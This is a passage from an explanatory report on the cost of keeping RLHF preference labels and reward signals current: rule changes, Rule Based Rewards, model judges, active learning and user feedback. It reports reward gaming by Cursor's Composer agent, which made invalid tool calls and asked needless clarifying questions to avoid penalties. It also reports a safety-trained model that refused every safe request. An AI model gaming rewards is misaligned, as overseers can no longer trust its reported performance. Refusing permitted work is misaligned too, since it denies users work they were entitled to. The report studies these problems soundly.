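| Relabel all the old comparisons | 0 | 10,000 | Nearly all prefer helping | $30,000 |

Counting each new label 16 times would have the same effect as buying 30,000 more, at no cost, but it would also multiply any mistakes in the new labels by 16.

Removing the affected comparisons is the cheapest option if the developer can find them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, automatically sorted requests into those the model should answer, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy. The automatic labels agreed with human ones 85%, 90% and 96% of the time, respectively. An imperfect search like this is good enough in the example, since policy training follows the majority of labels, but it is less adequate if the old labels outnumber the new ones by fifty to one.

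Relabelling has a different weakness, since both answers in a pair may break the new rule. If the rule requires safe partial help, and one answer is a flat refusal while the other gives dangerous instructions, neither should be labelled as preferred. The developer then needs new answers as well as new labels.

A developer also can't count on the rest of its data to outweigh a few bad labels. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human safety labels, it refused every safe request in their test set. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, so refusals appeared in the safety data as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set, but the other 99% contained no potentially unsafe requests and so probably had little bearing on when to refuse. The team corrected the balance by inserting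 refusals from a list of about 50 and trained again.

### How often the rules change

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and greatly expanded it in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four more revisions up to August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces OpenAI's note on another in October 2026. That is at least six revisions in about 20 months, two of them less than eight weeks after the previous one. The last column of the table is an inference from OpenAI's short descriptions.

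| Revision | Some of the changes | Possible effect on old labels |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More engagement with sensitive topics; plans to allow some adult content | Some refusals should now lose |
| 12 September 2025 | New refusal style, "safe completion"; principles for agents | Bare refusals may lose to partial help |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Some warm, agreeable answers should now lose |
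| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | The better answer may depend on the user's age |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer treatment of false premises; outdated guidance removed | Some labels lose their justification |
| 29 October 2026 | Five core values; some defaults adjusted; most detailed style guidance retired | Some style labels lose their justification |

The September 2025 revision could plausibly reverse a preference label. Suppose a user asks for malware. One answer apologises briefly and declines. The other also declines to write the code, but explains how such programs spread and how to protect a computer. Under the example rules that Mu and colleagues used, an ideal firm refusal contains only an apology and a statement of inability, so the first answer would be preferred. OpenAI expects safe completion to produce "more helpful and transparent model responses around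 safety boundaries", which would favour the second. The paper's rules are a simplified illustration, not OpenAI's real ones, so this example shows how a label could reverse, but not that OpenAI had to reverse any.

The rules for teenagers create a problem that relabelling alone can't solve. The correct label for a stored comparison of two romantic role-play answers may depend on whether the user is an adult or a 14-year-old. If the record doesn't indicate the user's age, the developer has to add that context before anyone can judge the pair.

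Anthropic also replaced its constitution for the Claude models in January 2026, moving from a list of separate principles to a longer text that explains the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a partly similar move, towards broad values that help a model in situations its instructions don't address. Broad values may need fewer revisions than detailed rules, but when they change, the affected labels are harder to identify. For example, a developer can search its data for malware requests more easily than for every comparison in which "care" should now count for slightly more.

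Most labels probably remain valid after a typical revision. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Labellers need examples most in those cases, so a revision can leave a developer with unclear instructions even where it hasn't reversed any rules.

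OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public complaints, problems found in testing, changes in higher-level safety rules and new products among the reasons for revising the rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A court case or a new law could therefore make labels out of date even if the model and its users stay the same.

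OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind the text. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, after the October 2026 revision, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the changes.

Rule changes make test sets outdated, just as they do training labels. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that OpenAI's models followed the Spec much better than the company's best system had the previous May, but noted that rule changes might account for some of the difference. If a developer rewrites a rule to match what its model already does, the model's score rises without any training. To measure real progress, the developer has to grade the old and new models against the same version of the rules.

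### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI designed Rule Based Rewards for a chatbot that its developer periodically fine-tunes to follow updated rules. They noted that human safety data is slow and expensive to maintain and can become outdated as models and users change.

Labels can also be wrong from the start if the instructions are unclear. In one experiment, labellers ranked answers to people who had mentioned self-harm. Some preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to someone in another country. Fixing this often means relabelling the answers or collecting new ones, even though the instructions may need only one more sentence.

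Their method leaves the rules out of the preference data and scores answers against them during policy training. It starts with propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "provides at least some of what the user asked for". The paper uses 21. Rules then state which combinations are desirable for each kind of request. The ideal answer to a request for malware apologises, declines and isn't judgemental, while the ideal answer to a harmless question helps the user.

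A grader, which is another language model, reads the request and the answer and judges each proposition. The team uses the probability it gives to "yes" as a number between 0 and 1. They chose a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at recognising disallowed content. The total reward for answer c to prompt p is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

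The first term is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons. Each feature φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. Each kind of request has only 18 to 23 features.

To choose the weights, the team had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules determine how these should rank, so no person has to compare them. Training then minimises the average of

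$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. In the earlier example, the stale reward model scored refusals 1.39 points higher than helpful answers. The rule-based part therefore has to score helpful answers 2.39 points higher than refusals to reverse the ranking by the required 1 point. Because the weights are fitted to the total score, they adjust to the existing reward model's bias. Fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

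Mu and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a reward model trained with outdated safety data. The policy trained with that reward model refused too often. Adding the rule-based score improved safety and reduced unnecessary refusals by 10%, without removing the old labels.

The method still uses some human labels. Researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 answers and used these labels to improve the grader's instructions. For the human-feedback baseline, experienced labellers rated four answers to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. If that work cost $6 per prompt, twice the earlier price of a general comparison, labelling 6,700 prompts would cost about $40,000.

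### How well the method worked

The main results come from models about the size of GPT-4. Researchers on the team judged answers to 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The F1 score is 2ab/(a+b), where a is the share of answers without unsafe content and b is the share of safe requests that the model didn't refuse. The last column comes from a separate automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

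| Training | No unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | No unsafe content on real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

Rule Based Rewards achieved the best F1 score because it avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. However, 4.8% of its answers to the real unsafe prompts contained unsafe content, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on human labels. F1 gives unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals equal weight, which is why even the model without any safety data scored higher than the human-label model. A developer worried mainly about rare, serious harm might reasonably prefer the human-label model, or use a stricter set of weights.

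The baseline was already a corrected version of the model that had refused everything, but it might have refused less with a better balance of examples, so it doesn't measure the best that human labels can do.

The results also depend on a capable grader. The table shows how often graders of four sizes judged the propositions correctly, and how often the resulting reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one for requests the model should answer.

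| Grader | Computing used to train it, relative to the largest | Average accuracy | Ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader was right less than half the time. Even the largest was right only 83% of the time when judging whether an answer fully complied with the request, compared with 99.6% when judging whether it contained threatening language. If 15 judgements were each right 93.6% of the time and their errors were independent, all 15 would be right for only 37% of answers. Ranking errors are much rarer because the weighted sum can still rank answers correctly when a few judgements are wrong. The measured rate of ranking errors may also be somewhat too low, because the team used the same grader to check the artificial answers in this test.

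### The work that remains after a rule change

With Rule Based Rewards, a developer still has to decide on the new rule and turn it into propositions. Researchers then revise the grader's instructions and check them against hand-labelled answers, repeating both steps until mistakes are rare. A new category of request may also need a classifier to find relevant prompts. The developer then generates new synthetic answers, refits the weights, trains the policy and reruns the release tests.

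Running the grader costs little. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter grader answers 20 questions about each of 6,000 responses and reads 1,500 tokens per question. At 25% of peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $60. Nearly all the expense comes from policy training, at the earlier figure of $16,000 per run, and from testing and staff.

Human labelling requires similar trial and error. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of labels and repeated clarifications, including of what they meant by "diverse" answers. But an improvement to the grader's instructions applies to every answer at once, whereas a clarification for labellers may require the developer to discard labels it has already bought. Some faults appear only after policy training, as with the model that refused everything, and collecting labels again at that point takes much longer than editing a grader.

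The approach suits rules that people can split into yes-or-no questions. "Don't use slang" is easy to check, but no short list of such questions captures whether an essay is good, so that judgement still has to come from the ordinary reward model. Later systems have extended the idea beyond safety. DeepSeek-V3.2's reward model for general tasks, for example, checks answers against written criteria specific to each prompt. This reduces human supervision, and Mu and colleagues warn that it can magnify a grader's biases.

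### Training a model to reason over the rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches the policy the text of the rules. First, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out how they apply before answering. A judge model with access to the same rules discards poor attempts. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the policy on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the rules scores the policy's new answers.

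When a rule changes, the developer edits the text and regenerates the examples, and no one has to compare answers. Producing 50,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $160 at 5% of peak speed. The policy still needs another training run because it has memorised the old rule. Some of the old reasoning may persist if the developer continues from the old policy, which is another reason to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

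OpenAI says such techniques help but are not a complete solution, because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For instance, a model might quote a rule correctly but apply it to a case the rule doesn't cover. Checking for this requires new test cases written for the revised rule, so testing still requires human judgement even if training no longer does.

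### Reading the rules at run time

A developer can avoid retraining by giving the rules to a separate classifier each time it checks a message. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from October 2025, takes a written rule and a piece of content from the operator and reasons about whether the content breaks the rule. A revised rule takes effect as soon as the operator supplies the new text.

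The cost then depends on traffic and hardly at all on how often the rules change. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter classifier reads 1,000 tokens of rules and a 500-token message, then writes 300 tokens of reasoning. At the speeds and prices used earlier, a million checks cost about $900. The $150,000 price of 40,000 usable comparisons would therefore cover about 160 million checks, which a popular chatbot could use up within weeks. Longer rules cost more. The Model Spec was 63 pages in February 2025, or about 40,000 tokens, and reading it for every message would raise the price to around $13,000 per million checks, unless the server stores the processed text for reuse. A smaller classifier, or one that activates only part of its network for each token, would be cheaper.

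Mistakes matter more when a classifier screens messages than when it provides a training signal, where some of them average out. Suppose 1% of messages break a rule and the classifier correctly labels 94% of both violations and acceptable messages, roughly the average accuracy of Mu and colleagues' largest grader. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 94 of the 100 violations and 594 of the 9,900 acceptable messages, so only 14% of the flagged messages break the rule. Blocking them all would annoy many users, but the developer could send them to a slower, more accurate check.

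A run-time classifier is also much better at enforcing stricter rules than at relaxing them. It can block a newly banned kind of answer the same day, but it can't make the model answer questions it has learned to refuse, as in the example with 8,000 old labels. That requires training the model again, or at least giving it new instructions in its prompt.

### Relabelling old comparisons automatically

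A model judge can also apply the new rules to stored answers, which keeps the rest of the RLHF pipeline as it is. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, developed a way to label pairs from a large set of rules. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Checking every pair against all 100 would be slow, and most rules would be irrelevant, so a trained classifier called the Rule Adapter picks five for each pair. It learns to favour rules on which the two answers differ most, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt:

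$$\big|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)\big| + \gamma\,\text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

Here ψ_i is an answer's score between 0 and 1 on rule i, sim(x, u_i) is the similarity between the prompt and the text of the rule, and γ sets the size of the bonus. A model judge scores both answers on the five chosen rules, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

Suppose answer A averages 0.70 across five rules and answer B averages 0.62, so the label favours A. The developer then rewrites one rule, and A's score on it falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while B's stays the same. A's average drops to 0.56, and the label switches to B. A developer that has saved the individual scores needs to rescore the answers only on the changed rule, which takes 80,000 judgements for 40,000 comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter judge reading 1,000 tokens each time, computing would cost about $25, compared with $120,000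 for general raters at $3 per comparison. An entirely new rule requires more work because the Rule Adapter has to learn when to choose it.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels of this kind. In January 2025 it had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard, ahead of more than 160 models, some of them many times larger. But they labelled a new synthetic dataset rather than updating old human labels after a rule change, so the use described here extends their work.

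Li and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical setting, the rules on which two answers differ most provide the most information about the true preference. In practice, though, a judge that misapplies a rule can produce a large difference between two equally good answers, and the Rule Adapter will then tend to select that rule. All five rules also count equally, so four minor advantages can outweigh one serious violation. A developer could limit both problems by having people check a sample of the labels that flipped between the old judgement and the new one.

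### When users' tastes change

People's preferences can drift while the written rules stay the same. Users who once liked long, enthusiastic answers may get tired of them. Unlike a rule change, this drift has no announcement date and no text to compare with an earlier version.

A company may need to keep adjusting a model's style even when users' preferences are stable. According to its 2026 release notes, OpenAI made the default personality more conversational in January and answers more measured in February, then reduced teaser-style phrases in March and bullet-heavy answers in May. Each new model had probably picked up a habit that people disliked, which is a likelier explanation than users changing their minds that often. If so, the old labels were still right and the policy had changed. Meta's reward models for its social chat product stayed accurate on earlier batches of preference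 data as new batches arrived, which also suggests that users' tastes drifted little over those few months.

A developer can test for drift by showing a sample of old pairs to current labellers with the original instructions. If labellers in the same period agree with each other 73% of the time, as they did for InstructGPT, but current labellers agree with the old labels only 65% of the time, something about the labellers has changed. The test doesn't show whether their tastes changed or the vendor recruited different people. With 2,400 pairs, it costs $7,200 and is precise enough to detect a difference of that size.

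Public voting sites are another source of recent preferences. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test set of 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. They note that they can repeat the collection at any time to reflect changes in preferences. But a new collection would also contain answers from newer models, so a reward model could score lower on it because of distribution shift rather than a change in taste.

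If tastes do drift gradually, a developer can give older comparisons less weight. Non-stationary DPO, a variant from 2024, multiplies each comparison's loss by a discount that depends on its age:

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here h_i is the quantity inside the logistic function in the ordinary DPO loss, T is the present, t_i is when the labeller made the comparison, and γ is a number below 1. With time in months and γ at 0.9, a year-old label counts 28% as much as a new one.

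Discounting labels by age works poorly when the rules change. In the earlier example, if the 8,000 old labels are a year old, a γ of 0.9 reduces their combined weight to about 2,260, which still slightly outweighs the 2,000 new ones. A γ of 0.8 reduces it to 550 and reverses the preference. But it also discounts every other comparison from that time, so 40,000 year-old labels on matters such as accuracy and clarity would count for no more than 2,750 new ones. A developer that knows which rule changed and when loses much less data by correcting only the labels that the rule affects.

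## Which cheaper signals can replace human comparisons?

A developer can have a model judge the answers, buy fewer but more informative comparisons, learn from what users do with the answers, or check results automatically. Each method replaces some human comparisons but still relies on people for part of the judgement.

### AI feedback

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early large-scale use of AI feedback. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against written principles and rewrote them, and Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten versions. Then a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and Anthropic trained the reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. The paper also introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Lambert says there was initially confusion about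 how RLAIF and Constitutional AI were related.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of AI labels for training, put the cost of a label at $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The human figure was based on a 304-word example at a cloud provider's rate of $0.11 per 50 words. The estimates left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling. The gap has since widened. As of 2026, Lambert puts the cost of a preference at $1 to more than $10 from a person and less than a cent from a leading model. At one cent each, 40,000 AI labels would cost $400, compared with $150,000 for the same number of usable comparisons from general raters.

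Lambert describes human data as noisy but not very biased, while a model judge tends to be consistent and to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs, and the other 10% all pair a confident false answer with a plain correct one, where it always picks the false answer. Human labellers are right on only 84% of pairs, the earlier estimate for InstructGPT, but their errors are spread evenly. Most human labels on the confident false answers are then still correct, so a reward model can learn to score those answers lower. All 4,000 AI labels on such pairs are wrong, so policy training would make confident false answers more common, even though the judge is more accurate overall.

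### How well model judges agree with people

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews the research on model judges and concludes that in subjective fields a well-prompted judge agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other. Much of the evidence comes from general chat, where strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

Results on specialist work are more mixed. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tested judges on advice for improving user interfaces. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

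$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If half of each side's answers are "yes", p_e is 0.5, which gives the percentages in the last column.

| Judge | Kappa | Equivalent agreement if p_e is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 with one extra sentence of instructions | 0.48 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.591 | 80% |
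| Human experts with each other | 0.724 | 86% |

GPT-5.4 at first approved 43% of the items that people had rejected, so the extra sentence told it to be more conservative. A judge's instructions can also affect the policy trained with it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a policy trained with a judge that had detailed instructions and reasoned before answering beat one trained with a basic judge 55–59% of the time.

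Model judges do better when they have specific criteria to check. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, had a security expert and three model judges grade the same work with the same rubric, a list of scoring criteria. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints. But only one expert took part, so the result doesn't show how closely the judges would agree with experts in general.

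A developer can correct some known biases cheaply. A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second. The developer can ask about each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, which raises the cost for 40,000 pairs from $400 to $800. Some judges also score everything too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which models graded essays more harshly than people did. Such a bias doesn't affect comparisons if it lowers both scores equally, but it matters if the developer accepts only answers above a fixed score.

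Judges also favour their own writing and text that resembles it, and asking twice doesn't correct that. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that two small judges in one study gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human ratings more closely than one large judge did. As with ensembles of reward models, a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes.

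Many biased labels from a model can be more useful than a smaller number of human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four classifiers to detect hate speech in German TikTok comments. Three did better with 24,774 labels from a GPT model than with 3,800 human labels, at a tenth of the cost. The fourth did better with the human labels. Detecting hate speech is a narrower task than judging the quality of an answer, so replacing human labels this way may work less well for preferences.

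### Do model judges go stale?

A judge can become outdated as the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using difficult maths problems and multiple-choice questions. They sorted models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of the maths problems on a single attempt, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the right verdict was known.

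On the maths problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. This could be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, so retraining is a better test of whether the judges were outdated. Judges retrained on the stronger models' answers always did better on those answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and lost little accuracy on the older ones. For two of the three models tested, continuing to train the old judge on new answers worked about as well as starting again. Most judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so changes in what users ask could also make a judge less accurate.

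Updating these judges was cheap because the maths problems had known answers. New training labels for tone or helpfulness would have to come from people or from another judge with its own biases.

A developer that prompts a current commercial model to act as judge avoids this retraining and can switch to a better model when one comes out. But the new judge may apply the same instructions differently, so pooling its labels with the old judge's can mix two standards. Checking a judge against 2,400 human ratings costs $7,200 at the earlier price, and the check is worth repeating when the developer replaces the judge or the policy's answers change substantially.

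### Sending only the hard cases to people

Mixing human and AI labels may not help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a policy trained on both kinds won 46–48% of comparisons with one trained on human feedback alone. A more selective approach is to have a model label everything and ask people only about the labels that look doubtful.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind from Microsoft. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model learns the most common patterns but doesn't fully fit the exceptions, so its scores sometimes contradict the labels. The method uses these contradictions to sort the pairs.

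The method keeps an AI label if the reward model's scores strongly support it, and reverses the label without human review if they strongly contradict it. People judge pairs from the uncertain region in between. The method then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and repeats the cycle.

On two public datasets, one of helpful and harmless answers and one of summaries, Xu and colleagues report that the method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Policies trained on the resulting labels did better than those trained on all the human labels. The next table applies the 7% figure to an order for 40,000 comparisons, at $3.75 per human label and one cent per AI label.

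| Method | Human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| General raters judge every pair | 40,000 | $150,000 |
| A model judges every pair in both orders | None | $800 |
| A model judges every pair once, and people judge 7% | 2,800 | $10,900 |
| The same, if hard pairs take people three times as long | 2,800 | $31,900 |

The saving is larger for specialist work. At the earlier price of $112.50 per usable comparison, expert labels for all 40,000 pairs would cost $4.5 million, compared with $315,000 for 7% of them.

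The method is weakest where the judge is consistently wrong. If the judge always prefers confident false answers, the reward model learns that preference as a common pattern. The affected pairs then look trustworthy, so people check them only if they fall in a small sample of the trusted labels. In the method Xu and colleagues describe, that sample contains less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 40 of 40,000 pairs. If 5% of the trusted labels were wrong, it would contain about two errors, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between people. Checking a random sample of 1,000 trusted pairs would cost another $3,750 and give a much better estimate of the error rate.

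Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human feedback later. For a developer that already has human data, this suggests using AI labels for routine updates and spending most of the human-labeling budget on difficult cases and on checking the AI judge.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A reward model learns much more from some comparisons than from others. A preference between two answers with the same content provides almost no information, and if one answer is obviously better, the reward model can already predict the label. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends choosing varied pairs with moderate differences in reward. It also found that comparing answers to different prompts made labelling more efficient.

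Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe the largest claimed saving, from a Google DeepMind project. Their algorithm trains a reward model and a policy together and repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A reward model with 100 small output networks predicts the winner of each pair. The networks share one large language model but start from different random weights, so they disagree most where they have learned least.
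3. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair on which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most and asks for a label.
4. The new labels update the reward model.
5. The reward model's scores update the policy, and the next batch begins.

The variance in step 3 distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a near-tie. If three networks all give answer A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and there is no reason to buy a label for that pair. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.107, so a label would help show which network is right. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

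Step 5 needed another change because earlier algorithms of this type often got suddenly worse after some number of batches. If the reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of beating its rival, training normally uses a strength of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 to reinforce that answer and −0.3 to discourage the rival. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to both strengths. Adding 0.05, for example, changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. This prevented the sudden decline in their experiments.

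With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. At $3.75 per label, that would reduce the cost from $750,000 to less than $75,000. The extra computing is cheap by comparison, since writing 16 answers of 500 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about one cent at the speeds and prices used earlier.

The saving over current practice would probably be smaller. Offline RLHF here means collecting every comparison from the original SFT model, whereas large developers already renew their data in rounds. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that collects data in rounds, and it did much better than the offline one. They report that earlier research on choosing comparisons reduced the number needed by a factor of two to five. For an order of 40,000 comparisons, that would reduce the cost from $150,000 to between $30,000 and $75,000.

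They also project that a million labels could match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold saving. For this, they fitted the win rate after n labels with a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants for each method. To get from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at a million, every tenfold increase in labels for the new method has to be worth roughly a 150-fold increase for the old one. The experiments used at most 200,000 prompts, so neither the million labels nor the billion has been tried.

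The same simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, provided all the labels and scored the final policies. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm learned the simulator's preferences efficiently, but people might not prefer the resulting answers to the same extent.

Human labellers would also make the process slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 312 batches, and each has to finish before the next begins. If 64 people worked in parallel and took five minutes per label, the labelling alone would take 26 hours, and they would all have to be available whenever a batch was ready. Data vendors deliver labels weekly, so few developers could buy them this way now. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that a continuous flow of labels makes quality control harder.

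Whether to use a separate reward model is also unsettled. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most recent methods do without one and add an exploration bonus to an objective like DPO's. Asghari and colleagues, however, could not make methods without a reward model competitive with their own.

### Learning from users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, trains on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the user can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

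$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the edit and for suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the users' responses cost nothing to label. The training method needs responses to the current checkpoint, so Cursor has to release each new one before it can collect data for the next training step. The release and data collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours.

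Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for instance, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks such as reading files, running commands and editing a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions to the current checkpoint into rewards, updates the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions.

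Cursor reported that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Without the starting rates or margins of error, it is hard to judge how much the first two changes mattered to users.

Composer also learned to get rewards without doing better work. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

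Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users depend on the result. That is plausible if the user can see the failure, as with a missing edit, but much less convincing if code appears to work and has a hidden security flaw. The user may keep the flawed code for months, and the system would count it as a success.

Code provides a clearer signal than general conversation because programmers can run it, and they keep or delete edits as part of their work. This provides feedback without a request for a rating. When a chatbot user stops replying, they may have found the answer, given up or left for some other reason. A false answer about history can also satisfy someone who doesn't know it is false. Meta found explicit ratings too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

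User signals also give the most weight to the most active people. If 10 users make 100 requests a day each and 90 users make five each, the first 10 account for 69% of the data, and people who disliked the product and left account for none. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, warn that feedback from a select group can skew a model towards that group's views. They propose predicting the whole range of opinions about an answer instead of a single score, although they tested this on opinions simulated by a language model.

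Privacy limits the data further. Code and conversations can contain trade secrets or personal information, and customers with the most sensitive work are probably the least likely to allow training on it, which makes the remaining data less representative.

A developer without a popular product may have to buy expensive records of user behaviour. An article on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported in November 2026 that some records sold for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (roughly $150 to $440), and that records of complete work processes could cost around 10,000 yuan. User signals are therefore a cheap substitute for comparisons mainly when a company already has the users and their permission.

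### Verifiable rewards and RL environments

An automatic check removes the need for human comparisons when success is clearly defined. In a reinforcement learning environment, a model works on tasks in a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website or a software project, and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. The grader only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one.

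A sound grader of this kind stays accurate however the policy changes, so the developer can reuse the task thousands of times. But building a task costs much more than buying a comparison. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so the $150,000 that buys 40,000 usable comparisons would pay for only 75 to 750 tasks. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack.

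Tasks still become less useful for training as the model improves. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one suggested retiring a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A developer therefore has to keep buying harder tasks. It also has to look for ways the model could cheat the grader, and fixing them often takes many revisions.

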